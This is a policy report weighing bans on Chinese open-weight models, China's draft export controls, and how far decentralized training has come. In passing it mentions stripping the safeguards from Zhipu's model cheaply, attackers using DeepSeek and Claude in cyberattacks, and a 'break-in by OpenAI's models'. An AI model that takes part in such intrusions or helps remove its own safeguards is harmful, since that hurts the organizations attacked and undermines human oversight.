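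That month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. A few days before the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table", as Uren reported. Moonshot denied the accusation and published the weights on schedule.

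US officials alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, a practice known as distillation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, also doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

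In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They said that Moonshot and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. They called this the core of the companies' development strategy. Even if Lambert is right about Fable 5, Moonshot could have copied older models.

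The number of tokens does not show how much the copying helped. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but developers mostly use another model's outputs late in training, when a small set of good examples can teach a model a lot.

Even if the distillation accusations are entirely correct, banning Chinese models is an indirect remedy. Chinese developers would lose some American customers but could go on copying. American companies can fight distillation more directly by finding and closing the accounts involved, without taking Chinese models away from people who already use them.

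### Sanctions on a developer

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what American companies could send it. Just Security calls it "puzzling" to use export controls to restrict what Americans get from abroad. Zhipu is already on the list and Americans can still download its models, which suggests that one of Axios's sources was wrong to think a listing would effectively cut off American access to a developer's models. A listing might still scare off some users, just as American suppliers dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list.

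Financial sanctions would be stronger because they could bar Americans from paying or dealing with the developer. They would hurt companies that buy access from the developer or need its permission to use a model. But Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny. This may change, because the House Homeland Security Committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which a company could not legally sign with a sanctioned developer.

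The legal basis for blocking a free download is also uncertain. Officials considered using a 1977 emergency-powers law, but it exempts "informational materials". This exemption was one reason a federal judge in 2020 blocked an order to remove TikTok from American app stores. No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights.

Just Security suggests that American AI companies take their complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can bar imports that infringe intellectual property. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that this power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet. The Commission therefore could not block model downloads unless Congress changed the law.

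### Hosting sites and cloud companies

A government can reach many more users by regulating the companies that store and run models. In 2025 the White House considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for a breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model is secure, so most would probably have removed the Chinese ones.

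Congress took a similar approach to TikTok in 2024. The law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies, and did not penalize users. TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day when the law took effect in January 2025. An open-weight model would be harder to remove because existing copies would keep working.

These duties would be most effective against large models. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and a user needs at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them. Few people own that many chips, so most users rent them from a cloud company or pay a service that does. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored the same way, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

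Duties on model-sharing sites and cloud companies would do less to keep a banned model from criminals than MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy reasons that criminals would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company to get the model. But Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site in China, and people can pass files directly to one another, as they did when Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023. MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres and wants China to help close this gap.

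Cloud companies would lose some business, but they could sell the same computing power to customers running other models. Most of the cost would fall on customers who use the foreign models and would have to replace them.

### A ban on possession or use

Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology in 2025. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls such drastic measures "imprudent and short-sighted". After the threats against Moonshot, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, but a ban would bring both companies more customers for their closed models. Their opposition is therefore some evidence that they expected the wider harm to outweigh this gain.

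Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It supported policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models but opposed a blanket ban on open weights. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of trying to get the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary safety framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

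For large companies, a ban on possession would add little to a ban on commercial use, because most would obey either. The possession ban would mainly affect researchers and hobbyists who keep models on their own machines. They produce little of the economic value but some of the security research. Finding their copies would require intrusive searches.

### Finding a renamed model

To restrict companies' use of Chinese models, a government needs some way to tell which models they use. An investigator who has a suspect model's weights can compare them with the original's. Adapting a model usually changes its weights only slightly, so the adapted model resembles the original much more closely than an independently trained model would. Without the weights, an investigator can give both models the same unusual prompts and look for similarities in the answers.

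Neither method is conclusive. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared weights and accused Huawei of basing one of its Pangu models on Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and no independent body settled the dispute.

Distillation makes tracing harder still, because a model trained on another's outputs may share none of its weights. It also makes a model's origin hard to define. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained on the outputs of its own R1 model, combining American weights with Chinese training. Regulators who ban "Chinese models" have to decide whether the ban covers an American company that trains Llama on R1's outputs, and the wording of the Homeland Security order leaves this unclear.

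A government may learn more by asking companies which models they use. The House committees got their details about Airbnb and DoorDash from company documents and briefings. They also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. With penalties for false entries, such a list would work well with companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. It would not catch a supplier willing to lie, and every supplier would have to do the paperwork, including the many that use no Chinese model.

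### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The House committees argue that the United States should act early because it acted too late against Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the company's equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment then required the $5 billion programme.

The comparison with telecoms equipment is right about how low-priced technology spreads, but it exaggerates the cost of removing a model. Engineers had to visit thousands of sites to replace telecoms equipment, whereas DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Carriers might otherwise have kept their equipment for a decade or more, while companies often replace a model within a year because a better one has come out. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, but the company using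 it usually knows where it is.

Even the Huawei programme cost only $5 billion, or about 0.016% of one year's American output. Small carriers could not have paid this themselves, so Congress did, but the cost did not affect America's economic rank.

Restricting foreign open-weight models early may cost more than removing them later. By rough estimates, banning all Chinese open-weight models would cost an extra $5–17 billion a year for the cheapest adequate closed models, plus a one-time switching cost of about $7.5 billion. If the United States waited, it would save the yearly cost until it switched, and even at the low end, a year and a half of savings would cover the switching cost. Both costs would rise as more companies used the models, so wider use alone doesn't make waiting more expensive than acting early.

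The better argument for acting early is that a model could do damage before anyone removed it. The committees warn that Chinese models' security flaws may escape ordinary tests. A hidden weakness in software that runs a power grid could cost far more than $7.5 billion. Removing a model in a week during a crisis would also cost a company much more than removing it with six months to plan. These risks are a good reason to act early in critical infrastructure, but a much weaker reason to do so for Airbnb's customer support.

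The US government's treatment of DJI, the Chinese drone maker, is a better precedent for a limited restriction. Police forces, farmers and utilities had come to rely on DJI's cheap drones. In December 2025 the government restricted new foreign-made drone models and components but let owners keep the drones they already had. A similar rule for AI could cover only new releases and let companies phase out their old models. Because AI models go out of date much faster than drones, companies would feel the loss within months.

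Any ban would cost less if a good American substitute existed. The committees examined whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and their recommendations include an American open-weight initiative (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). A separate bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

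### China's registration of AI services

China already decides which AI models may serve its public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which covers most chatbots. The requirement does not apply to research or to tools a company uses only internally.

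The assessment is mostly about censorship. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, which discourages developers from blocking every sensitive word.

Under the standard, companies that build a public service on someone else's model are also supposed to choose a registered one. In principle, this keeps foreign open-weight models such as Llama out of public services unless their developers register them. China therefore restricts the most visible uses of a foreign model but leaves research and internal business use largely unrestricted.

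Registration delayed some early products. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after getting approval. Five months was a long delay for an AI product that year, though Baidu may have needed some of that time to improve it.

Little evidence suggests that the delays accumulated. The number of registered services grew from about 60 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later and more than 700 by the end of 2025. The count does not measure quality, but Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier during this period. They would probably have fallen further behind if registration had substantially slowed progress every year. Registration could still have caused a small loss or discouraged start-ups that could not afford the testing, but nobody has measured either effect.

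China's experience is weak evidence of how much harm an American ban would do, because Chinese companies had their own excellent open-weight models and lost little by doing without foreign ones. China's registration requirement is better evidence that a government can screen AI products before they reach the public without badly damaging its industry. Just Security proposes a similar system for the United States, in which every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

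### Whom a ban would stop

The usual objection to a ban is that only law-abiding people would obey it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, says a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad would still download the models. In September and October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. A South Korean ban on using DeepSeek would not have stopped someone already willing to break the law.

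MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that criminals continue to do, and that driving a dangerous model underground makes it less attractive to ordinary users. Large companies, cloud providers and regulated industries probably account for most economic use of AI, and they generally obey the law. A ban could therefore end most economic use of the banned models even if determined criminals ignored it.

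A ban would cost more if more companies obeyed it. Replacing every Chinese open-weight model in the United States might cost $5–30 billion a year, according to the same rough estimates. The cost would be $0.5–3 billion if companies responsible for a tenth of the spending obeyed, and $4.5–27 billion if companies responsible for nine tenths did. The predictions that a ban would fail and that it would do great economic harm can't both be fully right, unless the ban would fail against criminals and harm everyone else.

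Whether the ban is worth the higher cost depends on its purpose. A ban meant to make the country less dependent on Chinese developers brings more benefit as more companies comply. But compliance by a company like Airbnb does almost nothing to stop cyberattacks, so a government with that aim would do better to spend the money on defending banks and power companies.

Even the $27 billion would be less than 0.1% of American output, though a country without its own AI companies would lose a larger share. Either country could avoid most of the cost by restricting foreign models only in government and critical infrastructure, where a hidden flaw would do the most harm.

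## What does a state give up by stopping its own developers from publishing weights?

A state that stops its own developers from publishing weights mainly risks losing the benefits it gets when foreigners use its models and build on them. Its companies lose fairly little, because they can still use closed models and usually other countries' open ones. The state can also act before the weights are published, whereas a ban on foreign open-weight models deals with copies already in circulation.

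### American law on published technology

American export rules generally don't apply to technology or software that anyone can get and freely pass on. This exclusion covers scientific papers, open-source programs, and weights posted on a site like Hugging Face. In principle, a company that needs a licence to send a file privately to one customer in China can post the same file online for everyone without a licence.

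The Biden administration kept the exclusion when it first tried to control model weights. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to almost any country. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the rule did not cover published weights. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer models as open ones improved. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August 2026.

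Politics helps explain why the rule covered only closed models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points to the backlash against a California safety bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that included open models. It also argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and that rivals could still get the weights through theft or intermediaries.

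In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's closed models, but American developers could still publish open weights without a licence. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

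The government could narrow the exclusion, but developers would probably sue on free-speech grounds, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech. Some judges have protected source code because programmers read it. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, although researchers study them to learn how models work.

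Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whichever way the courts decide. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor had to decide quickly and go to court to justify any ban. A licensing office that took three months, as the State Department did with satellite agreements, would struggle to meet that standard.

### China's draft controls

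Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The limits might have covered both open-weight and closed models, according to Stratfor's *China* (2026). Cheung and Wang report that officials also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

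Ten days later, at an AI conference in Shanghai, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two. The leaders of Chinese AI laboratories said they had felt no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

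On 16 October China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). A MOFCOM spokesperson explained how the proposal would apply to AI models (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table shows the treatment of models that contain restricted technology.

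| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer publishes new weights | Automatic licence, almost immediate |
| Foreigners use an app, a website or an API | Outside the controls |
| A small version runs on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The developer installs the model on servers abroad | Licence needed, though it may be automatic on the developer's own cloud |

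A Chinese developer could therefore keep publishing, but it would have to tell the ministry first. An "automatic" licence is little burden on the developer as long as the ministry keeps granting it automatically. If the ministry changed its mind, it would already have a procedure for stopping a release.

According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026), the draft would restrict large models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit but already public. Z.ai's delayed model of about 3 trillion parameters would need a licence if the limit stayed the same. The draft would completely ban exports of models trained on "core data", China's legal term for the data most important to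 national security, and of technology that uses AI to write malicious code.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there, and they must judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

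*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China had been using DeepSeek's models for almost two years by then, so the registration did not open a new market. But it suggests that Beijing wanted companies and foreign customers to know that open releases could continue. Two large companies completed registration within six days, though a start-up with no contacts in the ministry might wait longer.

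The public comment period closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no sign of a final list. In an October column for The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply but was not doing so. Foreign users do not seem to have left, since Chinese models still led on OpenRouter in late November.

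China's government censors the web but lets developers publish powerful models. Webster thinks officials are confident that they control online life well enough to allow this, because people must prove their identity to get online in China and running the best models can take millions of dollars of hardware. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China with these models, and that the United States, which does have it, already has better ones.

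### What publishing brings a country

The most obvious loss is foreign users. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had to publish its weights to enter the American market because Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen.

These users bring Chinese developers little money, because most of what companies like Airbnb spend on running the models goes to cloud providers. Even if Chinese developers received everything Americans might spend on running these models, deliberately set high here at $20 billion a year, it would equal about 0.1% of China's output. China may earn more indirectly, since people who build on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services.

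Foreign programmers also improve published models. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, and Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. But the number of derivatives is weak evidence of how much Alibaba learned from them. Developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama by early 2025, and Meta still lost its lead in open models. Just Security suggests that openness speeds up the adaptation of models more than it advances the frontier.

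Publishing may be more useful to China's chip industry. When the weights are public, Huawei and other chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to a popular model without waiting for its developer's help. A country could get some of this benefit by sharing weights only with its own chipmakers, but it would lose the work of foreign programmers.

Some Chinese scholars hope that open models will bring political influence too. Zhang Huibin, a law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, describes this as "using technology to carry rules", meaning that countries that adopt open Chinese models will also accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which promises to help developing countries catch up in AI.

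There is little evidence so far that downloading a model leads a country to adopt its maker's rules. Users can change the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. The maker seems more likely to gain influence over software tools and file formats, because many users would rather avoid the work of changing them.

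Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices of American closed ones. This could hurt American developers, who need the revenue to pay for research. It has not hurt them badly yet, since they still earn far more from AI than their Chinese rivals do.

A well-known open model helps a company recruit researchers and raise money, as DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese start-ups. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish weights in full and managers who cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's technology chief. If a state banned publication, some researchers might leave for countries that allowed it, but nobody has measured how many would.

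### Revenue and secrecy

Companies often have good commercial reasons to stop publishing weights even without a state order, because a developer that publishes them competes with every cloud company that can run a copy. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed while publishing most of the Qwen family. In the United States, some open-weight developers have struggled to raise money because investors doubt that free weights will pay, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

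A release restriction would therefore raise revenue at some companies and lower it at others. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter against limits on open weights published by Microsoft and Nvidia, shows who benefits from openness. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open models that other companies developed. DoorDash uses Chinese models, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that need cheap AI.

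The signatories' interests don't make their arguments wrong. But most of the benefits the letter lists, such as lower prices and control over one's own data, come from using open models. A country whose companies can download foreign weights keeps those benefits even if its own developers publish nothing. It would lose them only if it also banned foreign models, or if foreign developers stopped publishing.

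The other possible gain is secrecy. When Anysphere built on a Moonshot model, Moonshot's research helped an American company. A Chinese official who wants China to lead in AI could reasonably object to that. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the economist Cui Fan as saying that updating the export list helps keep Chinese technology from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners.

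But closing the weights protects only part of what a developer knows. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals can distil a closed model by training their own on its outputs, as American agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing. The developer can close suspicious accounts, but American companies' experience suggests that this takes constant effort.

### Misuse and the country of origin

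The security argument for restricting publication is that open models give criminals a capable assistant that nobody can switch off. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that people can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called that model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The model reportedly matched Mythos Preview, a closed model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

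The committees treat the attacks on South Korean banks, in which the attacker used a DeepSeek model, as an early warning. The case is good evidence that attackers use such models, but not that the attacks would have failed without one. If the attacker used DeepSeek's online service, a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the attacks.

Attackers misuse closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organizations. Anthropic could detect the misuse and ban the accounts, whereas the developer of an open model may never find out what people do with a downloaded copy.

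Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. The Microsoft letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. Vetted security teams could use closed models instead, but a small hospital or a volunteer software developer might not qualify for access, so restricting releases would probably still leave some defenders worse off.

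A domestic ban on use does almost nothing to stop an attacker who runs the model in another country. Stopping the developer from publishing would affect attackers everywhere, but how much would depend on what other developers published, because an attacker can switch to the next best open model.

Suppose the best Chinese open model is four months behind the frontier and the best American one is ten months behind. If only China stops publishing, attackers soon have to rely on American models and fall about six months further behind. If only the United States stops, attackers lose nothing, because they were already using the better Chinese model. If both countries stop and nobody else publishes a good model, attackers fall another month behind the frontier every month, unless they steal newer weights or get access to a closed service.

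Chinese open models were clearly ahead of American ones in late 2026, though the size of the gap is uncertain. A Chinese restriction on releases could therefore have done much more to stop misuse than an American one, which would have done little. The October version of China's draft would not stop misuse this way, because it automatically licenses open releases. The ban on technology for writing malicious code might stop a specialized hacking model, but many general-purpose models are also good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

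A delay of a few months can be useful if defenders get the newer model first. They can look for weaknesses in widely used software and fix them before attackers have a model as good. The benefit is smaller for organizations that take years to install fixes, as many hospitals and small utilities do.

Just Security proposes judging each model by the danger it adds to what is already available. If similar open models exist, one more adds little danger. If a model would be the first to give ordinary people serious help with a biological weapon, its developer could restrict it to vetted researchers. This would let most releases continue, but a regulator would have to test a model before publication and decide which models count as similar.

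### After American companies moved toward closed models

Opponents of release restrictions often argue that a country that stops publishing weights lets its rivals dominate open-weight AI. Hedlin warns that the United States would lose the open-weight market to China, and that more dangerous Chinese models would then spread around the world. The United States has never banned open releases, but several of its companies chose to publish less, which partly tests the argument.

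OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but not those of GPT-3 in 2020. Meta became the leading publisher of open models from 2023, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Nvidia kept publishing its Nemotron models, but no American company was regularly publishing its best model.

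The warning was right about open models, where Chinese companies then took the lead. Cheung and Wang report that in 2025 people downloaded more Chinese open models than American ones for the first time. In November 2026, according to IANS, the chairs of the two House committees said that American developers had yet to offer an alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility.

American developers fell behind in open models but kept their lead in AI overall. The best closed models were still American in late 2026, and Hedlin cites a count of 59 significant American AI models in 2025, compared with 35 Chinese ones. If publishing weights were essential to leadership, American developers should have started to fall behind in closed models too.

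This is an imperfect test because American companies kept publishing some models and Chinese models became much better and cheaper over the same period. DeepSeek would probably have won many users even if Meta had published as freely as before. Two years may also be too short for lost influence to show, since a student who learns to build with Qwen in 2026 may be choosing what a company uses in 2036.

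The United States could probably recover much of the open-weight market. Companies switch models often, and American developers already have the chips and researchers to make better open models. Hedlin proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe, capable open models, and that closed developers sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. Spending $50 billion would be a large subsidy, but it would be about 0.16% of one year's US GDP, which suggests that losing the open-weight market is not decisive as long as the money would win users back.

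China would probably find it harder to stop publishing weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. When a Chinese developer publishes its weights, foreign users run the model on their own chips, and the developer can use more of its scarce chips for research. China's draft leaves online access unrestricted, but this would not fully make up for a ban on open releases. A company like Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers in July, could not serve many more foreign users itself.

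## Can a state restrict AI that runs across many scattered computers?

If the large developers stopped publishing weights, people could try to train new open models by linking their computers over the internet. Kryś and colleagues thought decentralized AI could be especially important in that case. A government trying to stop such a project might have no single company to give orders to.

How much a state loses by imposing a ban depends on how good the models are and whether the ban covers training new models or only running existing ones.

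### Running a finished model

When a trained model runs across scattered computers, each computer holds some of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. These results are small. Many models with about 70 billion parameters represent each token as 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes, which a home connection can send in a few milliseconds. Delay is a bigger problem. If five computers take turns and each handover takes 50 milliseconds, a user gets four tokens a second. That is fast enough to read along with, but an AI agent that needs 10,000 tokens for a job would take about 40 minutes.

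Belshaw and Watson (2026), in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, describe a group's small-scale plan to run one model jointly on computers its members already use. This may suit people who don't want to send their questions to a big company's data centre. But a business that wants the same control can run the same weights on its own server. Banning the use of scattered computers to run a model would leave the model itself available, so the ban should cost the economy very little.

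### Why training needs fast links

Training is much harder to spread out. Each chip processes different examples and calculates how every weight should change. The chips then average their changes so that they all continue from the same weights. In a data centre they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

Home internet connections are far too slow for training a large model across scattered computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, exchanging one update would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

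Standard training also stops whenever one machine fails, because no chip can continue until all of them have sent their results. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, even though it owned and supervised all the chips (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Volunteers' computers join and leave far more often than that.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and only then do the sites combine what they have learned:

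*new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θₘ)*

Here *θ* stands for the weights all the sites started from, *θₘ* for the weights site *m* ended up with, and *α* for the size of the update. If *α* is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. The researchers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the data they send by a factor of 500.

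Sites can also compress what they send. In the training run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded them heavily, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This made each message more than 146 times smaller. The sites also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than in ordinary training. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

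But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the problem gets worse with more sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, is the largest model that a decentralized network is known to have trained from scratch. The table compares it with two earlier decentralized models and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. The computing figures for the last three come from a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would earn 25%.

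| Model | Parameters | Computing used (operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2, centralized (2023) | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 |

Consilience did no better than guessing, though its developers were still training it. Covenant-72B was a big improvement and showed that a network can train a respectable model over ordinary internet connections. But it only matched a model that Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier, while the best Chinese open-weight models trailed the frontier by months. Clark points out in *ImportAI 449* that leading developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, while Covenant-72B used about 160 at a time. Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in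 2025, took roughly a thousand times as much computing as Covenant-72B.

Open projects with a central organizer can also use more computing. In September 2026 the non-profit project Marin began training a model on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the model will train on 18 trillion tokens and use 23 billion of its parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb, that is about five times the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

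The Covenant-72B network was also less scattered than "decentralized" suggests. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few people have at home. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

Avraham and colleagues came closer to the original idea in July 2026 with Pluralis-8B. They divided the model itself among the participants, so that a home computer could hold one part. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. The network was 63% as efficient as a data centre with H100 chips. The model was nearly as good as the same model trained centrally, but its training used only about an eighteenth of the computing used to train Covenant-72B.

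Decentralized developers can get a much better model by starting from one that somebody else has published. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect used a network of more than 800 machines to further train QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This kind of training suits slow connections because most of the machines only have to generate sample answers and send them in. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the original. The approach also depends on companies like Alibaba continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, the networks could keep improving old models but would have to train new ones from scratch.

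### How far could decentralized training grow?

Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used for leading models had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that they will continue that long, because the networks would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. It considers two precedents. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, used people's home computers to simulate proteins. A network with its peak computing power could train a model with about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. The equipment that mines bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27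 operations, more than any model had used by the end of 2025. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

The bitcoin comparison is generous to decentralized AI, because people buy mining machines to earn money, and nobody has shown that a decentralized AI network can pay its participants as much as mining does. The training runs of 2026 also do not yet show 20-fold growth. Keeping up that rate would require a completed run 20 times the size of Covenant-72B by March 2027.

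Large companies can also use any method that makes scattered training more efficient. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2–5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters trained this way did about as well in tests as conventionally trained ones.

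Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could train a model across a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts, as much as several large cities. That would be hard to hide, and the company probably wouldn't want to.

### What a state can still act on

A decentralized network still needs chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explains that computing power gives governments strong control over AI because they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and because few companies make the hardware. Chip controls already limit who can buy a B200. But methods that work on consumer graphics chips, as Pluralis-8B did, would weaken this control. A government could restrict those chips too, but that would do much more harm because it would deprive gamers, designers and small businesses of them.

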